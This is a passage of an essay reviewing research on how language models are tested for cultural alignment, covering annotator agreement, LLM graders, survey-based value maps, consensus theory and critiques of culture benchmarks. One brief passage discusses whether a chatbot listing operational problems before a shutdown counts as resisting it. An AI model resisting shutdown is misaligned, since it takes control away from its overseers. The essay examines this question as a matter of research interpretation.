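One Filipino dialogue concerns *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting or attention can make someone ill, usually a child. The AI rejects *usog* as a medical explanation but agrees to help keep a log that records a visit alongside the symptoms. Annotators had to decide whether this was delusional sycophancy by choosing label A, B or C, each of which had a pre-written reason. The reason for A was that the AI treats *usog* as a credible way to organise the facts. The reason for B was that including the visit still lends the belief some legitimacy, and the reason for C was that the AI names medical causes first and the log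 is for a doctor. Ayad and colleagues present the dialogue as an example of how annotators in all 12 countries were lenient about delusional sycophancy.

They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they match perfectly. It counts a disagreement between A and C four times as heavily as one between A and B.

| Labels compared | Weighted kappa |
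|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and the human majority | 0.633 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and the human majority | 0.631 |
| Annotators from the same country, overall | 0.280 |
| Annotators in Nigeria | 0.543 |
| Annotators in France | 0.103 |

The graders agreed with the majority more closely than the annotators agreed with one another, which is possible because taking the majority view of five annotators cancels out some individual quirks. But where annotators agree as little as they did in France, five other people might easily have produced a different majority, so a grader's agreement with the majority means little.

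The same weakness affects the study's main claim about people. Ayad and colleagues wrote 11 questions about how to apply the definitions, such as whether help with a practical task validates the belief behind it. On four of them, majorities in different countries gave opposite answers, and the researchers infer that one universal ground truth misses cultural differences. But if people in every country were evenly split between A and C, the majority of five annotators would by chance be A in about half the countries and C in the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote separate dialogues for each country, so German and Nigerian annotators judged different stories. Cultural differences in judgement are still likely, but showing them would take more annotators and some shared dialogues.

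Arif and colleagues' graders did better, matching people's labels about 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.72 or 0.73). Both the graders and the people in that study were given the documented custom and only had to compare an answer with it. The CuBEs graders had to work out what a word like "sycophancy" covers, and cultures are more likely to differ on that.

### How a grader invents or hides a fault

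Psychiatrists generally don't call a belief a delusion if the person's community shares it. A grader that doesn't recognise *usog* as a common Filipino belief could mark a chatbot's reply as indulging a fantasy, even though a Filipino parent would have found it sensible. A grader told to respect local beliefs could make the opposite mistake and pass a reply that discusses *usog* but never suggests a doctor for a feverish child.

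Graders can also misjudge directness. In one scenario from Arif et al., a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors, and the documented custom is to point them out indirectly. A grader that equates honesty with bluntness would mark advice to follow this custom as flattery. A grader that rewards courtesy would miss the opposite failure, where the advice is so tactful that the colleague never learns about the errors. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts who reviewed a model's judgements of politeness found that it was reliable on words such as "please" and "thank you", but gave too much credit to hedges such as "maybe" and took "we" as a sign of solidarity when the speaker meant an institution.

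Graders may also disagree with users about harm. Among annotators in 12 countries, those in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines more often said a dialogue showed implicit stereotyping, while those elsewhere said it did so partly or not at all. If the difference is real, a grader trained to match the average rating across all 12 countries will pass replies that many Nigerians would object to.

Whether a behaviour counts as a fault can depend on an assumption in its name. Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, argues that AI safety researchers project intentions and personas onto models, and that this affects both how they build their tests and how they read the results. The term "self-preservation", for example, assumes a self with interests. A chatbot that lists operational problems before a shutdown may be resisting it or doing what a careful assistant should, and CuBEs asked its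 annotators to decide which. A grader that assumes such a self is more likely to choose resistance, much as some users looked for a hidden person behind a chatbot's words.

### Computational hermeneutics

A developer could give graders better instructions, perhaps written by the communities concerned, as some researchers do for generated images. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the deeper problem is the assumption that a cultural task has one correct result. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation that scholars developed for texts such as scripture, law and literature. Its best-known idea is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses the whole work to understand a line and the line to revise their understanding of the whole. Jones and colleagues read Sydney's declaration this way, since it makes more sense after an hour of requests for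 secrets than it does alone.

Kommers and colleagues argue that meaning depends on context, that several readings can be valid at once, and that readings naturally conflict. They want tests to run over many exchanges, include the people who use a system, and examine the setting as well as the output. Some evidence supports testing over many exchanges. In research they cite, models' relationship-building behaviour emerged only after several turns, so a test of single questions would probably miss behaviour like Sydney's.

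Kommers and colleagues also ask how to tell whether an interpretation is good, but they offer no procedure for deciding, which is a serious objection to using their approach for grading. Two readers may both know *usog* well and still disagree over whether the logged conversation shows respect for a worried parent or encourages a false belief. More context might not resolve the disagreement, and the developer still has to decide whether to change the chatbot. That makes it harder to keep the ambiguity open, as Kommers and colleagues recommend, than it would be with a poem.

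They could fairly reply that an ordinary benchmark doesn't settle such disputes either. Its makers choose an answer in advance, and the score doesn't show that choice. Some disagreements can also become factual questions. Researchers could find out whether parents who keep the log take a sick child to the doctor sooner or later than parents who don't. If the log makes no difference, the two readers may still disagree about whether the chatbot should help record the visit, and someone at the company will have to choose a rule. Publishing all five annotators' labels alongside the majority label would let users in Manila see how close the vote was.

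## Comparing models with survey answers from many countries

CuBEs relied on five annotators per country, too few to show what people there generally think. In its latest wave, which began in 2017, the World Values Survey interviewed 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States about religion, politics, family and trust. Its questions are multiple-choice, so researchers can also put them to a chatbot, and they now usually use the survey to assess a model's values.

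### Placing a model on the map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to map the world's cultures on two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular ones. A country's position depends on answers to ten questions, on topics such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, abortion and homosexuality.

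Principal component analysis reduces the ten answers to two numbers. It looks for weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the difference between respondents. A country's coordinates are the averages of its people's two sums. Researchers then have a model answer the same ten questions, apply the same weights, and measure the straight-line distance:

*d* = √((*x*_model − *x*_country)² + (*y*_model − *y*_country)²)

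Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. They told the models to answer as "an average human being", tried nine other wordings such as "a typical person" on all but the oldest model, and averaged the results. On a two-axis map of cultural values, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression on one axis. They varied more on the axis from traditional to secular values, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4 Turbo more traditional.

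OpenAI has since replaced those models, but newer ones lean the same way. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. When the prompt named no country, all five were close together on the self-expression side. Their average distance from the world's countries ranged from 2.2 to 3.2, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4o.

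The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. Errors can also cancel out, so a model whose answers are too devout on one question and too permissive on another may appear at the same point on the map as a country, even though neither answer matches that country's views.

### Telling the model where it lives

The easiest correction is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as someone born and living in a given country. With GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of the countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Tao and colleagues don't explain these increases. Perhaps the model exaggerates whatever makes a nationality distinctive.

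Eren and colleagues started with a simpler instruction, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country, and then automated the search for a better one. One language model proposed instructions, the model under test answered the ten questions under each instruction, and the software kept the instruction that gave the lowest average distance. The researchers measured the results on countries left out of the search.

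| Average distance | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The best of four search methods beat the hand-written line on every model except Llama 3.3, but across all four methods and five models, the search beat it in only 8 of 20 cases. The winning prompts work for new countries, but the search used the same ten questions throughout, so the prompts may do little more than shift the answers to those questions. Goodhart's law applies here too, because the search optimized for the distance itself.

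In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), a team that included an anthropologist, tried to bring ideas from fieldwork into prompts. They had models answer 30 survey questions in the role of real respondents, described by region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They matched 303 Egyptian profiles with 303 American ones and ignored questions that both members of a pair had answered alike. Their hard score is the share of answers identical to the real person's. Their soft score also gives partial credit, so an answer one step off on a four-point scale earns two thirds of a point.

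The researchers used "anthropological prompting", in which they asked GPT-3.5 to reason before answering and to consider how insiders and outsiders see a culture, the person's circumstances and experience, and cultural relativism. On the Egyptian survey, the soft score rose from 48.3% to 51.0% and the hard score from 24.4% to 28.4%, and the gaps between social classes narrowed.

The anthropological advice may explain little of the improvement, because the new prompt also let the model reason before answering, while the ordinary prompt allowed only a number. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no test of reasoning without the advice. In a separate comparison, asking the ordinary questions in Arabic instead of English improved GPT-3.5's scores by similar amounts, from 47.1% to 50.2% and from 23.4% to 28.6%. Prompting a model to imagine fieldwork also doesn't let it learn from people, as fieldworkers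 do by living among them.

### Retraining on survey answers

Retraining, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) retrained two small models and checked for which groups the results improved or worsened. They used one question, which asks how important God is in your life on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered it 100 times for each of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States.

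The researchers compared whole distributions of answers, because an average can describe almost nobody. The American average is 6.7, but 39% of Americans answer 10. Bielik, a Polish model, answered 5 about 90% of the time when it played an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move for the two distributions to match, multiplied by how far those answers would have to move. If everyone in a group answers 10 and the model always answers 5, every answer has to move five steps. Dividing by nine, the longest possible move on a scale from 1 to 10, gives 0.56.

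None of the three models tested did best on its home country, though Slovakia stood in for Poland, which this wave of the survey did not cover. The Chinese model Qwen did worst on Chinese respondents. It kept answering 7 or 8, while 52% of people in China answer 1.

Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained each model on the most common answers of the five groups it matched worst, using other survey questions that were not about religion. Bielik's five groups were all American, and its distance from them on the God question fell by 16.8% on average. Its distance from Chinese groups rose by 50.2%, and for elderly Chinese men with little schooling it more than tripled. The training had apparently raised Bielik's answers for every group, which brought them closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks but further from those of secular Chinese.

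Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning moved the bias from one group to another. Judging by their figures, it also added a little bias, since the average distance over all 63 groups rose from about 0.23 to 0.245. Bielik was still closer to the Chinese groups on average (0.25) than to the American ones (0.28), because it had started much closer to them. Qwen, which they trained on Chinese groups, moved 13.9% further away from those same groups. They suspect that its smaller size and earlier preference tuning were the cause, but they tested neither explanation. A method with fewer side effects would probably have to penalise changes for all groups outside the target, much as CoCoA does for neutral sentences.

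Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tries this along both axes of the map and reports that the values are entangled inside the models, which limits how well the method works.

### How much depends on the questionnaire

These measurements depend on a model giving reasonably steady answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 opinion questions and changed only the layout, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. This standard deviation is only about a third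 of the gap between neighbouring options on a four-point scale, so moderate instability in a model can hide the differences between countries on a typical question.

The researchers also tested whether models express cultural values while doing a task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did asking the model to act as an applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Preferences about hierarchy changed much less.

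Cultural prompting worked poorly in their tests. With a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. Part of this gap arises because national averages fall between the answer options, while a model usually has to pick one. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.50, and the nearest options are 0.33 and 0.67, even the closest option is more than twice as far from either average as the two averages are from each other.

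In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test made the model choose which lives to save. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. The forced choices may still show a habit of breaking ties one way, which even a person with no considered preference can have, but they are poor evidence of a deep conviction.

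The models' general lean towards self-expression probably holds up despite this criticism. Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues varied how they described the respondent but report no test with the answer options reversed, so a shared tendency to favour certain positions in a list could push all the models the same way. However, tests without opinion questions point in a similar direction. For example, Arora and colleagues found British and American answers over-represented in questions about food and leisure. Layout alone is also unlikely to explain a distance of 4 from Jordan. But it would be rash to call GPT-4o more Finnish than Dutch because its distance was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands.

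Survey answers also do not show how a model will behave in an ordinary conversation, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Khan and colleagues do not reject such surveys altogether, but recommend that researchers register their tests in advance, as many social scientists do, and invite others to try to overturn the results.

### Finding the answers without an answer key

A survey average can be calculated for any group of people, whether or not they share a view. Anthropologists have a formal method, cultural consensus theory, for first checking whether they do. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus*, soon after Derek Freeman's attack on Margaret Mead's account of Samoa had made anthropologists ask how ethnographers know what they claim to know. Ethnographers usually don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants to trust, and the theory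 estimates both from the pattern of agreement among informants. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most.

The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants answer independently, and that the questions are equally hard. Each informant has a competence *D*, the probability of knowing an answer. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random among *L* options. Two informants both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/*L*. Altogether,

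P(agree) = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*

Suppose two hosts in Tehran answer 100 yes-or-no questions about etiquette and agree on 82. With *L* = 2, *D*₁*D*₂ must be 0.64, because 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. If the hosts are equally competent, each knows 80% of the answers. But one might know everything and the other only 64%, and a single pair can't settle which is true. Three informants can:

| Pair | Agreement | Product of competences |
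|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86% | 0.72 |
| A and C | 77% | 0.54 |
| B and C | 74% | 0.48 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *D*_A² = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.6. With more than three informants, there are more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competence values that fit best.

The ethnographer then gives more weight to the more competent informants. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers "false", the probability that "true" is correct is 86%. If both say "true", it is 93%.

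Romney and colleagues tested the method on a quiz whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions and estimated each student's competence solely from the agreement among their answers. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, corrected for guessing. The method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers, and it still recovered 37 when they used only four of the students, two strong and two weak.

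Consensus analysis failed on a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most of the students wrongly believed it. The method recovers what a group agrees on, even when the group is wrong. This matters less for etiquette, because a first refusal is a courtesy in a community if practically everyone there takes it as one.

### Testing for a single culture

The theory includes a test of whether its assumption of a single answer key holds. The researcher puts the corrected agreement between each pair of respondents, which estimates the product of their competences, into a grid and calculates the grid's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern in the grid one underlying factor explains.

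If four informants all have complete knowledge of the same answer key, every entry in the grid is 1 and the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so one factor explains all the agreement. If they instead form two pairs, with perfect agreement within each pair and only chance agreement between them, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The two equal values indicate two answer keys, and pooling the four informants' answers would describe a culture that none of them has.

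Real data are messier, so researchers commonly ask that the first eigenvalue be at least three times the second and that no informant have a negative competence. In the student quiz, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five.

The test can miss a small minority. If 38 hosts share one code and 2 share another, the eigenvalues are 38 and 2, and the group passes easily. The method measures "competence" as agreement with the main pattern, so it gives the two dissenters a score of zero, although they know their own code perfectly. An ethnographer would need to talk to the low scorers to learn whether they are ignorant, eccentric or members of another community.

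### Language models as informants

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models. They had ten models answer 146 World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries, with six prompts each, and treated each of the resulting 60 sets of answers per country as an informant. For each subject, they compared the models' consensus with the human one. They also compared the strength of agreement within each group, measured by the share of variation that the first factor explained.

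On religious values, the models' consensus matched people's on every question in five ethnically diverse countries and on 80% of questions in five more homogeneous ones. The figures were 80% and 88% on corruption, but only 36% and 48% on science and technology. The models agreed with one another more strongly than people did in all these cases, and in 18 of the 24 combinations of subject and country group overall. Pothugunta and Lalor call it "consensus inflation" when models reach the same answer as people but agree on it too strongly. A user who asks several chatbots what Peruvians think of corruption may therefore learn the majority view but overestimate how many Peruvians share it.

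Some of that extra agreement comes from the study's design. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and six rewordings of a question put to the same model are not six independent informants, so the theory's second assumption fails. Pothugunta and Lalor fitted the prompts and the models separately and found that the subject still mattered most. But different models learn from much of the same text, so fitting them separately does not make them independent.

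The theory does not suit questions that have no culturally correct answer. The models' agreement fell furthest short on happiness and well-being in the more homogeneous countries. Those questions ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a safe home in the past year, and a model playing "someone from Greece" has no family to report on. The share of variation explained, which Pothugunta and Lalor report, is also a weaker check than the ratio of eigenvalues. The first factor can explain half the variation whether the rest is scattered noise or mostly explained by a rival factor, so readers can't tell from the share whether each country had a single view for the models to match.

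### Should a model match the average?

All the corrections above count it as an improvement when a model's answers move closer to a country's. Anthropologists have argued about a similar assumption since 1947, when the American Anthropological Association sent the United Nations a statement on the planned declaration of human rights. The statement, written mainly by Melville Herskovits, a student of Boas, argued that values are relative to the culture they come from, and that a declaration built on the values of Western Europe and America could not apply to all human beings. Critics replied that this left no grounds for opposing a society that oppresses its own members.

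In 1999 the association adopted a declaration defending the right of people everywhere to realise their capacity for culture. It said that anthropologists have a duty to protest when any society denies this right to its members or to others. The association still valued cultural difference, but no longer held that a custom deserves protection merely because it belongs to a culture.

The 1947 position provides the best argument for matching a chatbot to each country's survey answers. If no society's values are the standard for the rest, a company in California should not give Jordanians a chatbot with the outlook of Finland. But two of the ten questions on the map concern homosexuality and abortion. In a country where most respondents say homosexuality is never justifiable, a developer who reduces the distance between the chatbot's answers and the country's to zero has trained the chatbot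 to say so too, including to gay users who live there. Under the 1999 position, those users are among the people whose culture is at stake. Eren and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models less aligned with WEIRD populations gave more culturally varied answers but more often contradicted human rights principles.

The average also hides Jordanians who disagree with the majority, a common fault of benchmarks that sort cultures by country. A chatbot with one default cannot be close to both Jordan and Finland. Moving it to the middle of the map might suit nobody, and would also be a choice of values.

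Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as an average human being would, and its answers were roughly those of a Finn. This is a factual mistake about human beings, so criticizing it doesn't depend on one's view of relativism. A developer can correct the mistake without adopting anyone's values.

Much of the remaining dispute arises because the survey method doesn't distinguish between predicting a view and endorsing it. A student in Amman may ask a chatbot how her parents would react to the news that she is moving in with her boyfriend. She needs an accurate prediction, not the chatbot's opinion, and Jordanian survey answers are a good guide to her parents' reaction. A model that answers the questionnaire "as a Jordanian" shows only that it can make this kind of prediction. To find out what it would advise her to do, researchers would have to ask it for that advice.

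## An anthropological reading of twenty culture benchmarks

Survey researchers write their questions for people, but AI researchers have also built benchmarks to test what models know or assume about culture, usually with one correct answer per question. For *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, published in March 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues read twenty of these benchmarks closely to see what idea of culture lay behind each. Three of the four researchers had earlier helped devise anthropological prompting, but the team now argues that such prompts repeat the surveys' mistake of assuming that researchers can distil a culture from survey answers.

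### How one score became the measure of progress

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses archives and 45 interviews to trace AI's reliance on benchmarks to the 1980s. Until then DARPA, the US military's research agency, had given a few leading AI researchers large grants and asked for little evidence of results. The researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the question. When the funding ran out, Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a speech recognition competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant.

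In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later it won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the two contests did more to persuade researchers than years of argument had. Other branches of AI copied the format, and a record score eventually became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with much of AI's rapid progress. They also think the focus on accuracy discouraged work on other qualities, such as whether anyone can explain a model's output.

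Word accuracy was a crude measure even for speech, since it ignored meaning and idiom. But a recording contains particular words, and any careful listener can check the transcript. Researchers who applied the same format to etiquette had to decide for themselves which answers were correct, and few first decided what they were measuring. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found that none explicitly defined culture. In practice, the choice of data served as the definition. They counted 37 papers that used region as a stand-in for culture, 35 that used language and 17 that used both.

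General benchmarks also depend on who writes the questions. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, studied SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers. They found that one contributor's interest in the founding dates of Colombian places accounted for 2.7% of the test's 4,326 questions, or about 117. These questions made SimpleQA's coverage of poorer countries look better than it was.

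### Four framings of culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues sort the benchmarks by four framings:

- **Knowledge** means facts and traditions that a person can recall. BLEnD, with 52,600 question-and-answer pairs, might ask which dishes are typical at a child's birthday in Mexico.
- **Preference** means shared moral and social attitudes. Social Chemistry 101 collects 292,000 everyday norms.
- **Dynamics** means what people do in a particular situation, through talk, stories or displays of emotion. CuLEmo tests how well models understand emotions in six languages.
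- **Bias** means stereotypes. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on an American stereotype when a question is ambiguous.

Most of the prominent benchmarks test knowledge or preference. Anthropologists would mostly choose dynamics, because they have come to see culture as something people act out and argue over. The framings can overlap. For example, BLEnD appears under both knowledge and dynamics.

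### Six faults

The paper's main table marks each benchmark for six faults.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, of 21 rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on sites such as Reddit, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban | 20 | Social Chemistry 101 takes its norms from Reddit |
| Using a country as a stand-in for a culture | 6 | LLM-GLOBE equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" |
| Letting a few annotators speak for a group | 16 | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
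| Reducing moral judgement to a survey scale | 7 | MoralBench scores ethics with a theory built on WEIRD samples |
| Assuming that a group agrees | 6 | Social Chemistry 101 gathers varied explanations but trains models on the commonest answers |
| Removing context | 4 | CultureAtlas presents customs as isolated trivia |

AlKhamissi and colleagues follow the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that nation states are political constructions shaped by colonisation and migration. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still record nationality, since laws differ by country, but as one layer among several. A benchmark might also compare how judges, clerics, activists and families in one place use a word such as "freedom".

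Benchmark makers usually introduce the assumption of agreement when they collect several judgements on an item, keep the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. This is reasonable if the minority misread the question, but it loses information about the culture if they read it correctly and hold another view. All six benchmarks marked for this fault are also marked for the survey format, as one would expect, because a yes-or-no question has no place to record a dispute.

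### An empty plate in Egypt

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) gave models 2,633 very short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries and asked whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. Given only the country's name, the best models of the time judged 51% to 56% of the stories correctly. GPT-4 reached 87.6% when it was also given the relevant rule.

In one Egyptian story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer is that this is unacceptable, because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. The rule comes from two sentences in Scroope's *Egyptian Culture*, on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. Just above it, Scroope lists taking a second helping as a compliment, so Michael may have been about to compliment his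 host by taking more.

GPT-4-turbo wrote the stories from such rules, with instructions to leave out any sign of the country, which may be why the Egyptian host is called Tom. Rao and colleagues then had workers recruited in the United States, Mexico and India check, for a sample of 300, whether each answer followed from its rule. The workers could do this without knowing anything about Egypt. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas captures only the dominant narrative in each country.

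Egyptians' own accounts are more mixed. For *Investigating the factors influencing food waste behavior in the Egyptian society*, Adel, Dai and Roshdy interviewed 18 people, who described cooking far too much for guests as normal and generous. Most also felt guilty about waste on religious grounds, and some called it *haram*, or forbidden. They ate little among strangers, out of shyness, and more with family. Most had degrees, and they were mainly discussing leftovers from the whole meal, so this is only indirect evidence about a guest's plate. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *The Taste of Culture* advises overfed guests to eat slowly, because the host wants to see food on the plate. A column in Daily News Egypt says that table manners vary by place and social class within any culture.

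A spoonful of leftover rice, like the eyelid in Ryle's example, looks the same whatever it means. It may be a compliment, a sign of shyness or a way to keep the host from serving more. An empty plate may look greedy to one host and pious to another. The single answer "unacceptable" leaves out these possible meanings, and a model that considered them and decided Michael's behavior was fine among friends would be marked wrong.

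### Rewriting the item

AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of a benchmark's design, and community members to help write the scenes and scoring rules. Annotators should be able to explain their judgments and dissent, and the published data should show where they disagreed. The paper doesn't rewrite any items, so the following example of how the Egyptian one might change is invented.

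Karim, a 27-year-old from Cairo, is eating with his fiancée's parents in Tanta for the first time. Her mother has refilled his plate twice without asking, and her father has just said that throwing food away is *haram*. Karim is full but still has some rice and a piece of chicken left. He slips out to ask a chatbot whether he has to finish.

The researchers would show this to, say, twelve Egyptians of different ages, classes and regions, and correct whatever seemed false to the participants. Each participant would then advise Karim, give a reason and say what most people around them would expect. Adel and colleagues' interviewees said that meat seldom goes to waste, so some participants might tell him to eat the chicken and leave the rice, an answer that a yes-or-no item could not record.

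Suppose seven of the twelve people would leave some food and five would finish everything. The researchers can score a model's prediction with the pretraining penalty, −log *p*, either against the majority's answer alone or averaged over all twelve answers.

| Probability the model gives to "leave some" | Penalty against the majority answer | Average penalty over all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.92 |
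| 58% | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Scoring by the majority answer favours the model that is nearly certain, while scoring by all twelve answers favours the one that expects a split. Twelve people are too few to estimate that split precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere from about 30% to 86%. Their reasons help to distinguish real disagreement from careless answers. If all five who would finish mention religion, they probably share a view, and consensus analysis over many such scenes could test whether they follow different norms from the others. The researchers would still have to decide what counts as good advice to Karim, perhaps a reply that recognises his dilemma and that at least some of the twelve would accept.

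### Errors in the table

The table has 21 rows for twenty benchmarks in both the preprint and the published version. The extra row is probably CoCo-LM, for which the paper cites *COCO-LM* (2021). That article presents a method for pretraining language models, and its conclusion reports better accuracy on two general language tests but doesn't mention culture. The published paper's appendix calls it a "pretraining objective", yet the main text still gives it as an example of culture as dynamics. Removing it leaves twenty rows and lowers the count for the first fault from 20 to 19. The other counts stay the same.

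The appendix also cites unrelated papers for CASA and CultureAtlas, and the text and table are inconsistent in several places. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ and CASA in the text for missing context, but don't mark either for it in the table. NormAd isn't marked for using countries, although it assigns every story to one. It is marked for relying on online platforms, although its rules come from a website based on community interviews. Moral Stories is given as an example of culture in context, but is marked for lacking context. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't explain who assigned the marks or how they settled disagreements, although they ask benchmark makers to record theirs.

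The faults can still be real, as the Egyptian item shows, but the counts are not reliable measurements. The sample also can't support general claims, because AlKhamissi and colleagues picked it by hand. The published version drops the preprint's description of it as "representative". They also left out PRISM and two other datasets that they credit with "significant strides" towards pluralism, so the sample may make the field look worse than it is.

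They built no new benchmark to show that their advice works. One test would be to rank several models on the original Egyptian items and again on rewritten ones, then have Egyptians ask the models ordinary questions and rate the answers. If the rewritten items didn't predict those ratings better than the originals, rewriting them would not be worth the effort.

### The reply that only simple formats scale

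Asking twelve informants about each NormAd story would take a lot of work. It would require 31,596 answers from 75 countries, and these could become outdated as customs change. Simple items are also easy to rerun on every new model. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that surveys appeal to researchers because they allow large-scale comparisons. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the usual contrast between Western and other regions sociologically problematic but useful in practice, because it shows that models serve some people worse than others.

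Language models have made longer formats easier to produce. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) hides a culturally sensitive detail inside an ordinary request to test whether the model detects it unprompted. Grading the replies is harder to automate. *JuICE* (2026) contains 7,470 annotations of cultural and linguistic errors in models' long answers, and automated graders consistently missed subtler cultural errors that local residents spotted. Simulated informants are also a poor substitute for people. When Yao and colleagues had models play members of four Asian communities, the answers varied less than real people's and were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued.

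A developer could reasonably keep thousands of simple items and check a few hundred with local informants to learn where the items mislead.

Newer benchmarks still mostly use country as a proxy for culture. *XL-SafetyBench* covers ten country-language pairs, and Arif and colleagues scored each scenario against one documented custom. Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that using this proxy in CuBEs risks flattening local differences.

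### Re3Culture

Re3Culture, a dataset Yao and colleagues released in October 2026 from their study of four Asian countries, addresses more of the criticism. They recruited over 150 people per country and checked for lasting ties to the community through language, residence and family background as well as nationality. They kept each person's answers separate. Participants picked situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and distinctive of it. They gave both their own answers and the answers their community would expect, along with the values behind each.

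This preserves differences that a majority vote would erase. Two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public order, so they might well disagree about a true report that caused panic. Separating personal from expected views would also help with the Egyptian dinner, where a guest may hate waste and still believe his hosts want food left over.

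Re3Culture still names its cultures by country, although it records ethnic groups within Singapore and regions within China. Its more serious weakness is that software chose the candidate questions before any participant saw them. GPT-5.2 discarded those it classified as involving no real conflict of values. Another filter kept a question only if language models answered it differently when role-playing different cultures. If the models wrongly give the same answer for Koreans and Japanese, this filter removes the question that would have exposed the mistake. Participants could reject a question but had to choose another from the same pool. Letting each participant add one situation of their own would be an easy way to find out what the filters miss.

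## Communities judging AI images of their own culture

Re3Culture's participants judged situations described in words. An image generator has to supply many more details, because everyone it draws needs a face, clothes and surroundings, even if the user mentioned none of them. If most of its training pictures come from a few countries, it tends to draw those details from the same places. Developers have tried to correct this, but Google's attempt went wrong in public.

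### Google's correction to Gemini

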